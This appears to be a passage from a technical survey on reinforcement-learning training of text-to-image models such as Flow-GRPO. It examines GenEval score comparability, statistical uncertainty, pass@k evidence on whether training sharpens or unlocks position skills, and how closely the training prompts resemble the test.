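TempFlow-GRPO changes how training assigns credit to early and late denoising steps. Advantage Weighted Matching (AWM) returns to the ordinary flow-matching loss and weights each picture by its advantage. Its developers argue that updates like Flow-GRPO's amount to the same kind of training with noisier targets. They report speedups of 8 to 24 times, measured in GPU hours instead of steps. GRPO-Guard, from the Flow-GRPO team, corrects the clipping. DiffusionNFT contrasts good and bad pictures and needs no stochastic sampler.

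Step counts are a poor guide to efficiency here. The supplement to *GRPO-Guard* describes a setup without the KL penalty, and *Flow-GRPO* reports that training without this penalty reaches the same score sooner but produces worse images. GRPO-Guard's short training time may therefore come partly from its better clipping and partly from the missing penalty. SuperFlow's developers stopped training at a fixed number of steps to compare efficiency, so its GenEval score of 0.80 is not a final result.

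PromptRL's 0.97 comes from two models trained together on the same reward. A language model rewrites the prompt, and an image generator draws from the new version. With the original prompts, the generator scores 0.94, which would be the fair number to compare with Flow-GRPO's 0.95, because rewriting prompts can raise scores a lot even when the image generator stays the same. An earlier rewriting method, RePrompt, raised FLUX.1-dev's overall score from 0.66 to 0.76 and its position score from 0.22 to 0.62.

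PromptRL's score also depends heavily on how many of its training pictures are drawn from the original prompts. For each prompt, the model draws eight pictures, some from the original wording and the rest from rewritten versions. The generator scores 0.94 on original prompts when two of the eight come from the original wording, 0.77 when one does, and 0.83 when none do. Wang and colleagues explain that a single picture from the original wording nearly always scores lower than the rewritten ones, so the model learns to avoid it. The scores of different methods can therefore differ by more than 0.1 because of a setting that a summary table would leave out.

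UniRL-Zero shows that training on GenEval's templates doesn't always raise the position score much. Wang and colleagues attached a 1.6-billion-parameter image generator to a language model and trained it on 50,000 prompts generated the same way as Flow-GRPO's. Counting rose from 0.62 to 0.80 and attribute binding from 0.58 to 0.79, but position rose only from 0.32 to 0.35. When the language model first reasoned about the prompt and wrote a fuller one, position reached 0.50. If the version without reasoning had matched Flow-GRPO's 0.99 on position, its overall score would have been 0.91 instead of 0.80. They do not explain why position lagged, but the base model, the length of training and the mix of prompts could all have contributed.

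### Why papers give different scores for the same model

*PromptRL* lists Flow-GRPO at 0.92, with scores lower than the original paper's by 0.06 on attribute binding, 0.04 on counting and position, and 0.03 on colours. Wang and colleagues tested models with 20 steps at 1024 × 1024 pixels, while Flow-GRPO's developers trained at 512 × 512 and tested with 40 steps. The number of steps is an unlikely cause, since Zhang and Liu found no loss at 25. Resolution is a more likely one, because Flow-GRPO's training had not included the 1024 × 1024 size, and Zhang and Liu's check at that size covered only the base model.

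Guidance could also affect the size of the reported gain. A model that needs guidance usually follows prompts less well without it, so a team that measures the base model without guidance starts from a lower score and reports a larger gain, even if the trained model is no better. None of the tables behind the later scores lists the guidance setting.

DiffusionNFT's 0.88 may not be comparable with the score of a model trained only for GenEval. According to *PromptRL*, DiffusionNFT trains in several stages and adds rewards along the way, so the 0.88 may come from a model that also trained for legible text and human preference. PromptRL's own GenEval score drops from 0.97 to 0.93 when it trains on three rewards at once. The 0.88 also comes from a paper on a competing method, in the same table that lists Flow-GRPO at 0.03 below its published score.

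Base-model scores have the same problem. *PromptRL* lists SD3 Medium at 0.62 in one table, copied from the Qwen-Image paper, and "SD3" at 0.58 in another, from its own tests. These may be two versions of the model or two measurements of the same one. A method's calculated gain over "SD3" could therefore differ by 0.04 depending on which score is used as the baseline.

Two papers may agree because they copied the same number. *Flow-GRPO* and *PromptRL* both list Janus-Pro-7B at 0.80 and Show-o at 0.53, but neither team measured these models. Copying can also introduce mistakes. For DALL-E 3, *Flow-GRPO* gives 0.87 for two objects, 0.47 for counting and 0.83 for colours. *UniRL-Zero* gives the same three numbers for counting, colours and two objects, in that order. The scores for Stable Diffusion XL are shifted in the same way, so *UniRL-Zero* probably lists these scores in the wrong columns.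 The overall averages are unaffected, but using that table to compare skills would lead to wrong conclusions.

### Is 0.97 better than 0.95?

Part of any difference between two scores is chance, because new seeds give new pictures. Suppose a model passes a share $p_s$ of its $n_s$ pictures on skill $s$. The standard error of its GenEval score, which is the typical size of the chance variation from seeds, is then at most

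$$\frac{1}{6}\sqrt{\sum_{s=1}^{6}\frac{p_s(1-p_s)}{n_s}}.$$

This is an upper limit because it treats every prompt within a skill as equally hard. The model actually passes some prompts on every seed and fails others on every seed, so new seeds don't change the results for those prompts.

With four pictures per prompt, attribute binding contributes 0.86 × 0.14 / 400 = 0.0003 to the sum of variances for the trained model. All six skills together give 0.0007, so the standard error is at most 0.0044. In 95% of repeats, the trained model's score would fall within about 0.009 of its long-run value, and the base model's within about 0.017. High scores vary less because changing the seeds rarely changes the result when a model passes nearly everything.

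The difference between a model at 0.95 and one at 0.97 has a 95% range of about ±0.011, so a gap of 0.02 would probably be real if one team scored both models on the official prompts with the same settings. The survey gives only a rounded 0.97 for TempFlow-GRPO. Its true lead over Flow-GRPO's reported score could therefore be anywhere from 0.01 to 0.03, and chance could explain a lead at the low end.

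The prompts are also a sample, since GenEval's templates could have produced others. Zhang and Liu estimated this uncertainty by repeatedly redrawing prompts at random from the official list. Under the strict rule, the trained model's 95% ranges run from ±0.01 on single objects to ±0.05 on colours and attribute binding. Combining the six skills gives a range of about ±0.014 for the overall score. Two models tested on separate sets of prompts would need to differ by about 0.02 before the choice of prompts became an unlikely explanation for the gap. A smaller difference is enough if both are tested on the same prompts, since a prompt that is hard for one model is often hard for the other.

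A difference of 0.02 is small, equivalent to about a dozen of the 553 prompts going from always failing to always passing. Two prompts, "a purple bear" and "a brown orange", can together change the score by 0.004. The standard Flow-GRPO checkpoint fails both on every seed, while the version trained without the KL penalty passes them almost every time. The two versions have the same overall score, although the one trained without the penalty produces worse-looking pictures.

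The differences between laboratories are larger than any of these errors. If *PromptRL* used the usual four pictures per prompt, the standard error of the difference between its score for Flow-GRPO and the originally reported score is about 0.007. The actual difference is 0.03, about four times as large, so chance is a poor explanation. Different settings or weights must account for most of it. A score of 0.97 in one paper and 0.95 in another therefore doesn't establish that the first method is better. Comparing the two checkpoints would require scoring both with the same prompts, seeds, resolution and guidance. Comparing the methods themselves would also require training more than one model with each.

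## Did the model learn new compositions, or draw its good images more often?

SD3.5-M, the base model, already solves most GenEval prompts on some seeds but not others. Training could have raised its score by making these successes more frequent, or by enabling the model to solve prompts it practically never solved before. Zhang and Liu found both effects in the public Flow-GRPO checkpoint. On single objects, two objects, counting and colours, training mostly made existing successes more frequent. On position, the trained model reliably solves prompts that the base model almost always fails.

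Zhang and Liu used the same seeds for both models to generate the 32 pictures per prompt, with a sampler that adds no further noise, so any difference between the two models' pictures for the same prompt and seed comes from the weights. They applied the strict rule. None of the 553 prompts occurs in Flow-GRPO's training set.

The paper is a preprint. Under the authors' direction, Anthropic's AI agent Claude Code wrote the experiment code, ran the experiments and drafted the text, which the authors reviewed and edited. A separate agent session checked the draft against the raw results. A gross error is less likely because the checkpoint's official score came out close to the published one, and because the success counts printed for the hardest prompts match the averages the paper reports. An independent repeat would still be useful, and fairly easy because the checkpoint is public.

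### Success in k attempts

The study uses pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ pictures sampled for a prompt is correct. If each picture is correct with probability $p$, then pass@1 is $p$ and pass@k is $1-(1-p)^k$.

In practice $p$ is unknown. The obvious estimate puts the observed success rate into this formula, but it comes out too low on average, because the formula is curved. An unbiased estimate uses the sample directly. If $m$ of $n$ pictures are correct, it is the share of all possible groups of $k$ pictures that contain at least one correct one:

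$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-m}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}.$$

Suppose 5 of 32 pictures are correct and $k = 8$. There are 10,518,300 ways to choose 8 pictures from all 32, and 2,220,075 ways to choose 8 from the 27 wrong ones. The estimate is therefore 1 − 2,220,075/10,518,300, or about 0.79. Putting 5/32 into the simple formula gives 0.74.

Pass@k, averaged over many prompts, shows how a model's successes are distributed among them. A model that solves each prompt half the time has a pass@1 of 0.5 and a pass@8 of 0.996. A model that always solves half the prompts and never solves the rest has a pass@1 and a pass@8 of 0.5, because more attempts don't help it.

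Zhang and Liu use pass@k to separate two kinds of gain. In sharpening, the trained model more often draws correct images that the base model could already draw. Its pass@1 rises to what the base model reaches in a few attempts, while pass@32 hardly changes. In unlocking, the trained model solves prompts that the base model did not solve even with repeated sampling, so pass@32 rises too.

Each skill is labeled using $k^*$, the smallest $k$ at which the base model's pass@k reaches the trained model's pass@1. A skill counts as sharpened if $k^*$ is at most 32 and training raises pass@32 by no more than 0.02. It counts as unlocked if the base model's pass@32 is below the trained model's pass@1, and as mixed otherwise.

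They also track zero-coverage prompts, which the base model never solves in 32 samples. The model may still be able to solve these prompts. With a 9% success rate, it would fail 32 times in a row about 5% of the time, so 32 failures only show, at 95% confidence, that the rate is below 9%. After 128 failures, that limit falls to 2.3%.

### Results by skill

The table gives the results under the strict rule. The last row averages over prompts instead of skills, so it differs by about 0.01 from the GenEval score under the same rule.

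| Skill | Trained pass@1 | Base samples to match it ($k^*$) | Base pass@32 | Trained pass@32 | Zero-coverage prompts solved | Their mean success rate after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single object | 0.98 | 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 | – | – |
| Two objects | 0.95 | 10 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1 of 1 | 0.97 |
| Counting | 0.94 | 8 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1 of 1 | 0.91 |
| Colours | 0.89 | 5 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 1 of 4 | 0.16 |
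| Position | 0.94 | more than 32 | 0.69 | 1.00 | 31 of 31 | 0.93 |
| Attribute binding | 0.79 | 8 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 9 of 10 | 0.24 |
| All prompts | 0.91 | 31 | 0.92 | 0.99 | 43 of 47 | 0.72 |

On the first four skills, one picture from the trained model is about as likely to be correct as at least one of 4 to 10 pictures from the base model. Pass@32, the share of prompts solved at least once in 32 attempts, barely changes. Zhang and Liu label all four skills as sharpened. But the base model already solves 347 of the 353 prompts for these skills within 32 attempts, which left only six for training to unlock. The results therefore don't show whether training could have taught the model harder counting or colour tasks.

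The trained model solves three of the six prompts that had seemed outside the base model's reach: "a carrot and a couch" on 31 of 32 seeds, "four benchs" on 29 and "a purple carrot" on 20. The base model also solves these three, but rarely, succeeding on each between three and seven times in 128 attempts. Neither model ever solves the other three, which are colour prompts such as "a purple bear".

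The results for attribute binding are mixed. The trained model's pass@1 matches the base model's pass@8, which is consistent with sharpening, but pass@32 also rises by 0.08. The trained model succeeds at least once on nine of the ten zero-coverage prompts, though most of those nine still fail on most seeds. It now succeeds on "a blue pizza and a yellow baseball glove" in 25 of 32 samples, but on "a red train and a purple bear" in only one. It never succeeds on "a black kite and a green bear" because it draws the kite as a bird of prey.

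The label for attribute binding also depends on the scoring rule. Under the official rule, it counts as sharpened, because an extra object was the only reason the base model failed on six of the ten prompts. The other five labels stay the same.

The base model needs 31 samples to reach an overall average of 0.91 on the benchmark, but that figure doesn't describe any single skill. It is that high only because the model's score on position prompts rises so slowly with more samples that every other skill has to be close to its maximum first.

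Training removed very little of what the model could already do. The success rate fell by more than 0.1 on only one of the 553 prompts, "a person and a snowboard", which went from 25 successes in 32 to 21. The base model solved 24 prompts on every seed, and after training its success rate on each of them was still at least 0.96.

### Position

Position pass@1 rises from 0.16 to 0.94. Because 32 base samples did not match that, Zhang and Liu drew 128 for every position prompt.

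| Attempts $k$ | Base model's pass@k on position |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.36 |
| 8 | 0.48 |
| 16 | 0.60 |
| 32 | 0.72 |
| 64 | 0.81 |
| 128 | 0.89 |

Even with 128 attempts, the base model solves fewer position prompts than the trained model solves in one attempt. The value at 32 attempts is 0.72 here and 0.69 in the earlier table because this estimate uses all 128 pictures instead of the first 32.

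Even with deeper sampling, the base model never solved 11 of the 31 zero-coverage prompts, including "a carrot left of an orange" and "a hair drier below an elephant". The trained model solves these 11 at a mean rate of 0.92. The base model solved the other 20 only one to seven times each. For "a cup left of an umbrella", for example, the base model succeeded in 4 of 128 samples and the trained model in 32 of 32.

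A prompt chosen because it failed 32 times will tend to do better when sampled again, so a fair estimate should leave out the 32 pictures used to choose it. In the remaining 96 pictures per prompt, the base model succeeded 56 times out of 2,976, or 1.9%. After training, the rate is 93%. The base model could therefore draw most of these layouts, but so rarely that a user would hardly ever have seen one.

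#### Objects and arrangement

A position prompt requires the model to draw both objects and arrange them as asked. The detector's output can be used to measure success at each task separately.

| Position prompts | Both objects, before | Both objects, after | Arranged as asked when both are present, before | Arranged as asked when both are present, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left of | 0.37 | 0.98 | 0.21 | 1.00 |
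| Right of | 0.36 | 0.96 | 0.21 | 0.96 |
| Above | 0.38 | 0.96 | 0.62 | 0.99 |
| Below | 0.49 | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.99 |
| All | 0.40 | 0.96 | 0.39 | 0.98 |

The strict success rate is the product of the two, which was 0.40 × 0.39 = 0.16 before training and 0.96 × 0.98 = 0.94 after. Each factor grew about two and a half times, so they contributed almost equally to the sixfold rise. The two-object prompts test whether the model draws both objects, and the gain there is sharpening. The position prompts differ because the arrangement of the objects also changed.

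The base model drew 128 pictures for each of the 31 zero-coverage prompts. Both objects appeared in 1,114 of these pictures, and 56 of those 1,114 (5%) had the requested arrangement. On the other 69 position prompts, the arrangement was right in 48% of the pictures that showed both objects. For "a book above a laptop", the base model drew a book lying on the laptop, and for "a cake below a baseball bat", the detector found both objects in none of the first 32 pictures. After training, the arrangement was right in 98% of the pictures that showed both objects, both on the zero-coverage prompts and on the other 69.

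These figures don't show exactly what the model learned. The base model does equally badly on "left of" and "right of", as one would expect if it mostly ignored those words and placed objects in its usual layouts. If so, training may have taught it to follow the words more than to draw layouts it couldn't draw before. Counting how often the base model draws an object on the left when the prompt says "right" would help check this, but the paper doesn't report that count. For odd scenes, such as a refrigerator above a baseball bat, the layout was probably new to the model.

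#### Does the starting point matter?

Zhang and Liu rely most on another comparison, in which they grouped the prompts by how often the base model had solved them and looked at each group's success rate after training. The number of prompts in each group is in brackets.

| Base successes in 32 | Position, after training | Other five skills, after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.93 (31) | 0.31 (16) |
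| 1–2 | 0.91 (21) | 0.44 (15) |
| 3–8 | 0.97 (23) | 0.82 (56) |
| 9–16 | 0.95 (18) | 0.93 (91) |
| 17–32 | 1.00 (7) | 0.97 (275) |

On position prompts, how often the model succeeded on a prompt before training makes almost no difference to how often it succeeds afterwards. This suggests that the model learned something that applies to position prompts in general. On the other five skills, prompts with few successes before training still lag behind afterwards, as we would expect if training only made existing successes more frequent. Unlike the rise in pass@32, this comparison doesn't depend on how much room a skill had left to improve.

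The two columns contain different kinds of prompts, though. On the other five skills, the base model fails every time on only 16 of 453 prompts, and several of those involve a word that the model interprets differently from the detector. On position, it fails every time on nearly a third of the prompts, and most of those are ordinary. Some of the contrast between the columns may therefore reflect which prompts are in the first row. The nearly constant success rate on position is still strong evidence on its own.

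#### The detector's mistakes

The same detector supplied the reward and scored all these successes. Its mistakes can inflate pass@k, because one wrongly accepted picture is enough to count a prompt as solved. If the detector wrongly passed 2% of pictures, a prompt that the model never draws correctly would have a 48% chance of counting as solved within 32 attempts.

Such errors make the base model's coverage look larger than it is, so they bias the results towards the label "sharpened". They can't explain why position looks "unlocked", unless the trained model has learned to draw pictures that the detector wrongly accepts. Zhang and Liu had no human ratings to rule that out.

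### Three ways to divide the gain

The strict score, averaged over prompts, rises from 0.506 to 0.913. Zhang and Liu divide this gain of 0.407 in three ways because "how much of the gain is new?" can mean several things.

The 47 prompts that the base model never solved account for 15% of the gain (0.061), and the other 506 account for 85% (0.346). The 15% is a low estimate of how much of the gain came from learning new compositions, because a position prompt that went from one lucky success in 32 attempts to 32 successes counts entirely towards the 85%.

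Position accounts for 35% of the gain and the other five skills for 65%. About 22 of the 35 percentage points for position come from prompts that the base model had already solved at least once. If training taught the model something general about position, the share of the gain from unlocking new compositions is closer to 35% than to 15%. However, about half of the improvement on position came from drawing both objects more reliably.

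The third division is the most practical: how much of the gain could a user have had without training, by drawing several pictures from the base model and letting the detector choose? If any of $k$ pictures is correct, the detector picks it, so the success rate of this method is the base model's pass@k. For prompt $i$, let $b_i$ be the base model's pass@1, $b_i(k)$ its pass@k, and $t_i$ the trained model's pass@1. The share of the gain recovered is

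$$R(k) = \frac{\sum_i \big[\min\big(b_i(k),\, t_i\big) - b_i\big]}{\sum_i (t_i - b_i)}.$$

Without the minimum, selection's extra gains on easy prompts would hide its failures on hard ones. For example, the base model draws "a cow and a horse" correctly on 9 of 32 seeds and the trained model on 30. With four base samples, the chance that at least one is correct is 0.75, which recovers 72% of the gain on this prompt. With eight, the chance is 0.95, slightly above the trained model's 0.94, so selection recovers the whole gain.

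| Base samples to choose from | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All prompts | 34% | 59% | 73% | 81% | 85% |
| Position | 12% | 26% | 41% | 54% | 63% |
| Other five skills | 46% | 76% | 90% | 95% | 97% |

On GenEval tasks other than position, picking the best of eight images from the model before reinforcement learning recovers nine tenths of the gain from training. On position, it recovers less than half, and picking from 32 images still recovers less than two thirds.

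Selection requires generating eight pictures and running the detector on each to deliver one, while the trained model generates one picture and needs no detector. Selection also requires a machine-readable list of what the picture must contain, which GenEval's templates supply but an ordinary user's prompt does not. A team can avoid repeating selection for every request by training the model on the selected pictures. *Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models via Intermediate Distribution Shaping* (2025) shows that this kind of training can amount to maximising a reshaped reward under a KL penalty, so selection and reinforcement learning are more similar than they seem.

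### How one training run could do both

Zhang and Liu first consider an update from a single group of pictures. The update makes the group's better pictures more likely, and because the network responds smoothly to its input, nearby seeds also start to produce them. In the limit, every seed would produce one of the group's best pictures without a separate selection step. This sharpens the model's output, but the model can't learn from the group an arrangement that appears in none of its pictures.

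But the same weights serve all prompts, so training on one prompt changes what the model draws for others. Let $J(c)$ be the training objective for prompt $c$, $\eta$ the learning rate, and $\tau'$ a sequence of denoising steps that leads to some picture for another prompt. To a first approximation, one update on $c$ changes the log-probability of $\tau'$ by

$$\eta\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\tau')^{\top}\,\nabla_\theta J(c).$$

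The result is positive when the two gradients point in similar directions, so that the weight change that helps with $c$ also makes $\tau'$ more likely. Suppose the base model fails on both "a cup left of an umbrella" and "a cow left of a bench" because "left of" has little effect on its images. Training on a chance success for the cow prompt then also helps with the cup prompt, even if the model has never produced a correct image for the cup prompt.

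On this account, unlocking requires a weakness that many prompts share, successes on at least some of those prompts, and enough such prompts in training for what they teach in common to dominate. Position meets all three conditions because the base model gives too little weight to position words but still gets some pictures right, and position prompts are the largest share of the training prompts. When a failure comes from how the model handles a single word, as with the purple bear, successes on other prompts don't help.

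The account fits the data, but Zhang and Liu tested only its consequences. They did not measure whether the gradients for different position prompts align, which is the central claim. The effects of the three conditions also can't be separated using the public checkpoint. Counting had a large share of the training prompts too and shows no unlocking, but the base model already solved nearly every counting prompt within 32 attempts, so few were left to unlock. Zhang and Liu also link the result to Flow-GRPO's fixed noise, which the model can't increase on hard prompts. Testing that link would require a method that trains without a stochastic sampler, such as DiffusionNFT.

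Their own smaller training runs do support one prediction, that sharpening comes first and unlocking only after much more training.

A second public checkpoint, which the Flow-GRPO team trained to render legible text, shows both effects within one skill. Zhang and Liu gave it 200 prompts that each ask for a quoted string and counted a picture as correct if a text reader recovered the string exactly. Pass@1 rose from 0.19 to 0.64, a level the base model reaches with 12 samples, and pass@32 rose from 0.79 to 0.97. The trained model correctly rendered 37 of the 42 strings that the base model never got right, but its mean success rate across those 42 was only 0.35. Pass@32 rose by 0.11 for strings of up to 13 characters and by 0.26 for those of 17 or more, where the base model had scored lower. The success rate after training still depended on the rate before, unlike on position.

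### Turning the training up and down

Training changed only the LoRA adapter, so multiplying the adapter by a number $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 gives a model between the base model ($\lambda = 0$) and the trained one ($\lambda = 1$), with no further training. Zhang and Liu tested five values of $\lambda$ with 16 seeds per prompt.

| $\lambda$ | Position, pass@1 | Position, pass@16 | Two objects, pass@1 | Two objects, pass@16 |
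|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.16 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.99 |
| 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.96 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| 0.75 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

With half the adapter, the model solves nearly every position prompt within 16 attempts, though it fails on 41% of single attempts. Pass@16 always rises ahead of pass@1. For example, a prompt that succeeds on 10% of attempts already has a pass@16 of 0.81. The gap is therefore not evidence that the model first becomes able to produce an arrangement and only later produces it reliably.

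The experiment shows that the whole change lies along a straight line in the space of weights, with no sudden jump on the way. It gives little evidence of the order in which the model learned things, since training may not have followed that line. Scores on two-object prompts rise most over the first half of the adapter's strength range, while scores on position prompts rise most between 0.25 and 0.75.

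### The same dispute about language models

Researchers have argued since 2025 about whether reinforcement learning teaches language models to solve new problems. The setting is similar to that of image generators. A model writes several solutions to a maths or programming problem, a program checks the answers, and training makes the correct solutions more likely.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared the pass@$k$ scores of trained models and their base models. The trained models scored higher at $k = 1$, but the base models overtook them once $k$ reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a maths benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 percentage points ahead at $k = 128$. On a 2024 competition exam, a base model solved nearly every problem that its trained version solved.

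Yue and colleagues also read solutions to the hardest problems by hand, because faulty reasoning can still produce the right answer. Of 25 hard school-level problems that the base model answered correctly at least once, 24 had at least one correct derivation. Zhang and Liu's study doesn't include a similar check of its images. Their result also differs in that the base image model doesn't overtake the trained one on any skill within 32 samples.

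Later work found the same pattern on a smaller scale. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) took 29 maths problems that a model got wrong before training and right afterwards, and gave the base model 64 attempts at each. The base model solved all 29. This test is weaker than Zhang and Liu's because a single wrong answer before training was enough to include a problem. *Re²* (2026), which presents a method that lets a model abandon a solution and start again, reports that questions its base model could not solve at all stayed unsolved after training.

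*ProRL* (Mingjie Liu and colleagues, 2025), the best-known argument for the other side, reports that longer training extends what a model can solve. In *MATH-Beyond*, Mayilvahanan, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues (2025) tested two versions of the model released with *ProRL* on 115 problems that its base model had failed 1,024 times each. Given the same number of attempts, the two versions solved 7.8% and 9.6% of the problems. The trained image model does far better on the position prompts, solving all 31, most of them on nearly every attempt.

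The reward may explain part of this difference. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out that with a yes-or-no reward, a model learns nothing from a group in which every solution fails, so it can't learn from the hardest problems. In their experiments, ordinary reinforcement learning lowered average pass@256 by 0.5 percentage points. Adding a few worked solutions from a stronger model for problems near the limit of the model's ability raised pass@256 by 9.8 points over the base models. Flow-GRPO gives partial credit, so the model can still learn from most failed groups, but on position prompts it learns only to produce the right objects from them, not to arrange them correctly.

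The two sides also use "sharpening" to mean different things. In Zhang and Liu's study, it means favouring correct pictures, which requires a way to judge correctness. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, by Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), it means favouring the solutions to which the base model already gives high probability, and these need not be correct. Zhang, Lu and colleagues tried to reproduce a trained model's gain with this second kind of sharpening. It gave no consistent gain on 120 competition problems, while training had raised pass@1 from 10% to 19%. Substituting the trained model's choice at about 4% of the positions in the text recovered 90.5% of the gain from training.

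A controlled experiment partly reconciles the two camps. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) trained small language models from scratch on artificial arithmetic problems of 2 to 10 operations, so they knew exactly what the base model had seen. Reinforcement learning then raised pass@1 on problems of that length but not pass@128. On longer problems, it raised pass@128 by up to 42 percentage points if the training problems were just beyond the base model's range, at 11 to 14 operations. Training on much longer problems, which the base model almost never solved, did not have this effect.

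GenEval's skills fit this pattern. The base image model could already solve almost every counting and colour prompt within 32 attempts, so only its reliability could improve. On position prompts, the model had room to improve but already succeeded sometimes, and coverage grew most there. This is only an analogy, since nobody controlled what SD3.5-M was trained on before reinforcement learning. Still, it suggests that language-model studies that report one pass@k curve for a whole benchmark may be averaging over skills that behave differently, as the 31-sample figure does for GenEval.

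## How closely do the training prompts resemble the test?

Flow-GRPO's training file contains none of GenEval's 553 test prompts, but training and test are otherwise nearly the same task. The training prompts follow GenEval's templates and name the same 80 kinds of object, and both use the same detector to evaluate the pictures. The table lists what training and test could have in common and how to check whether each similarity matters.

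| Feature | Shared in the released Flow-GRPO run? | How to test its effect |
|---|---|---|
| Exact prompt | No | Compare similar prompts inside and outside the training file |
| Template | Yes, for five of the six skills | Train or test with other wordings |
| Object names | Yes, all 80 | Leave some objects out of training |
| Scorer | Yes | Judge the pictures by other means |

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026), a study of language-model benchmarks, calls it "benchleaking" when test examples enter a model's training data, and "benchmaxxing" when a developer optimises for a benchmark without using its test examples, for instance by training on similar ones. Flow-GRPO is an openly disclosed case of benchmaxxing. The study measures leakage by marking every leaked example as wrong and recomputing the score. No test prompt leaked into Flow-GRPO's training data, so this correction would leave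 its score of 0.95 unchanged. The correction therefore can't show how much of the score comes from familiar templates and objects.

### What the training file contains

Liu and colleagues generated their training prompts with GenEval's official scripts and removed those that appear in the test. They treated prompts that differ only in the order of their objects as the same, so they removed "a photo of a laptop and a book" because the test contains "a photo of a book and a laptop".

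The released file has 50,000 lines, in the ratio 7:5:3:1:1:0 for position, counting, attribute binding, colours, two objects and single objects. Zhang and Liu counted 33,199 distinct prompts among them. The table gives their counts for each skill. The last two columns follow from the number of objects, colours, numbers and positions that the templates can combine.

| Skill | Lines | Distinct prompts | Possible prompts outside the test | Share of these in the file |
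|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single object | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Two objects | 2,941 | 2,941 | 6,221 | 47% |
| Counting | 14,706 | 160 | 160 | 100% |
| Colours | 2,941 | 686 | 696 | 99% |
| Position | 20,588 | 20,588 | 25,180 | 82% |
| Attribute binding | 8,824 | 8,824 | more than 500,000 | under 2% |

The file has no single-object prompts because none were left. There are 80 object names, and the test uses all of them.

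The counting template allows 240 prompts. The test uses 80 of them, and the training file contains the other 160, each repeated about 92 times on average. A test prompt such as "a photo of four handbags" is not in the training file, but the file usually includes the same object in a different number, such as two or three handbags, and it includes four of many other objects. For colours, only ten possible prompts are in neither list. A new prompt for either skill is a new combination of objects, numbers or colours that training has covered many times.

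Two differently worded position prompts can also describe the same picture. "A dog right of a tie" means the same as "a tie left of a dog", but both the order of the objects and the direction have changed. If the removal step checked only object order, it missed these rewordings. Since the file contains 82% of all possible position prompts, it would then probably include rewordings of about 80 of the 100 test prompts. Zhang and Liu's data suggest that this would help the model very little, because it gains very little from having trained on a particular prompt.

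The file contains under 2% of the possible attribute binding prompts, by far the lowest share for any skill, but nearly all of the possible colour prompts. The trained model still fails most often on these two skills, so the number of different prompts doesn't explain the remaining failures.

### Does the mix of skills explain the gain?

Each skill's share of the training prompts is close to its share of the published gain, but Liu and colleagues gave more prompts to the skills where the base model was weak. Those skills also had more room to improve, so the two shares would tend to be close even if the mix of prompts had no effect.

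The table adds each skill's share of the base model's failures, computed from the published scores before training.

| Skill | Share of training lines | Share of distinct prompts | Share of the base model's failures | Share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single object | 0% | 0% | 1% | 1% |
| Two objects | 6% | 9% | 10% | 11% |
| Counting | 29% | 0.5% | 23% | 24% |
| Colours | 6% | 2% | 9% | 6% |
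| Position | 41% | 62% | 35% | 40% |
| Attribute binding | 18% | 27% | 22% | 18% |

The base model's failure rate on each skill predicts the gain about as well as the training mix does. If training had removed the same fraction of failures on every skill, the last column would be nearly the same.

Shares of the training lines also match shares of the gain less closely under the strict rule. Two-object prompts make up 6% of the lines but account for 19% of the gain, while counting prompts make up 29% of the lines and account for 17% of the gain. The two-object share of the gain is larger partly because position and attribute-binding prompts also name two objects and reward the model for drawing both. In total, 65% of the lines give the model practice at drawing two objects.

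A skill can improve a lot with few distinct prompts. Only 160 of the distinct training prompts (0.5%) are about counting, yet the strict success rate on the 80 counting prompts in the test rose from 0.55 to 0.94.

A matching training set is also not enough by itself. Wang and colleagues trained their *UniRL-Zero* model on the same kind of prompts, and its position score hardly improved. To find out what the mix of prompts contributes, a team would have to train the same base model on several mixes.

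### Does it help to have trained on the exact prompt?

Zhang and Liu tested the released checkpoint on a second set of 256 prompts about 20 of the 80 object classes. The training file happens to contain 132 of these prompts, so they can be compared with the other 124 within each skill. The table gives success rates under the strict rule, with the number of prompts in brackets.

| Skill | In the training file: before | After | Not in the file: before | After |
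|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two objects | 0.40 (30) | 0.92 | 0.41 (18) | 0.97 |
| Counting | 0.54 (31) | 0.97 | 0.55 (16) | 0.92 |
| Colours | 0.73 (39) | 0.95 | 0.68 (8) | 0.95 |
| Position | 0.19 (32) | 0.92 | 0.15 (15) | 0.82 |

Prompts in the file do not score consistently higher than other prompts on the two-object, counting and colour tasks. The difference is only 0.05 even on counting, where training repeats each prompt dozens of times.

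The two groups of position prompts differ by 0.10, and nearly all of that difference comes from four prompts that the base model never solved in 32 samples ("zero-coverage" prompts). The trained model solves these four at a mean rate of 0.48. The file contains eleven other zero-coverage position prompts from this set, which the trained model solves at a mean rate of 0.84. Without the zero-coverage prompts, the two groups end at about 0.94 and 0.96.

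Four prompts are too few to show that training on a prompt matters. The official test is better evidence because none of its 100 position prompts are in the training file. The model scores 0.94 on them, and 0.93 on the 31 with zero coverage. It can therefore solve position prompts reliably without having trained on those exact prompts.

### Objects left out of training

Liu and colleagues checked whether the gain depends on the tested objects appearing in the training prompts. They trained a separate model on prompts about 60 of the 80 object classes and tested it on the other 20. Its score on those 20 rose from 0.64 to 0.90, while the ordinary run, trained on all 80 classes, went from 0.63 to 0.95. So most of the gain carried over to objects that were not in the training prompts.

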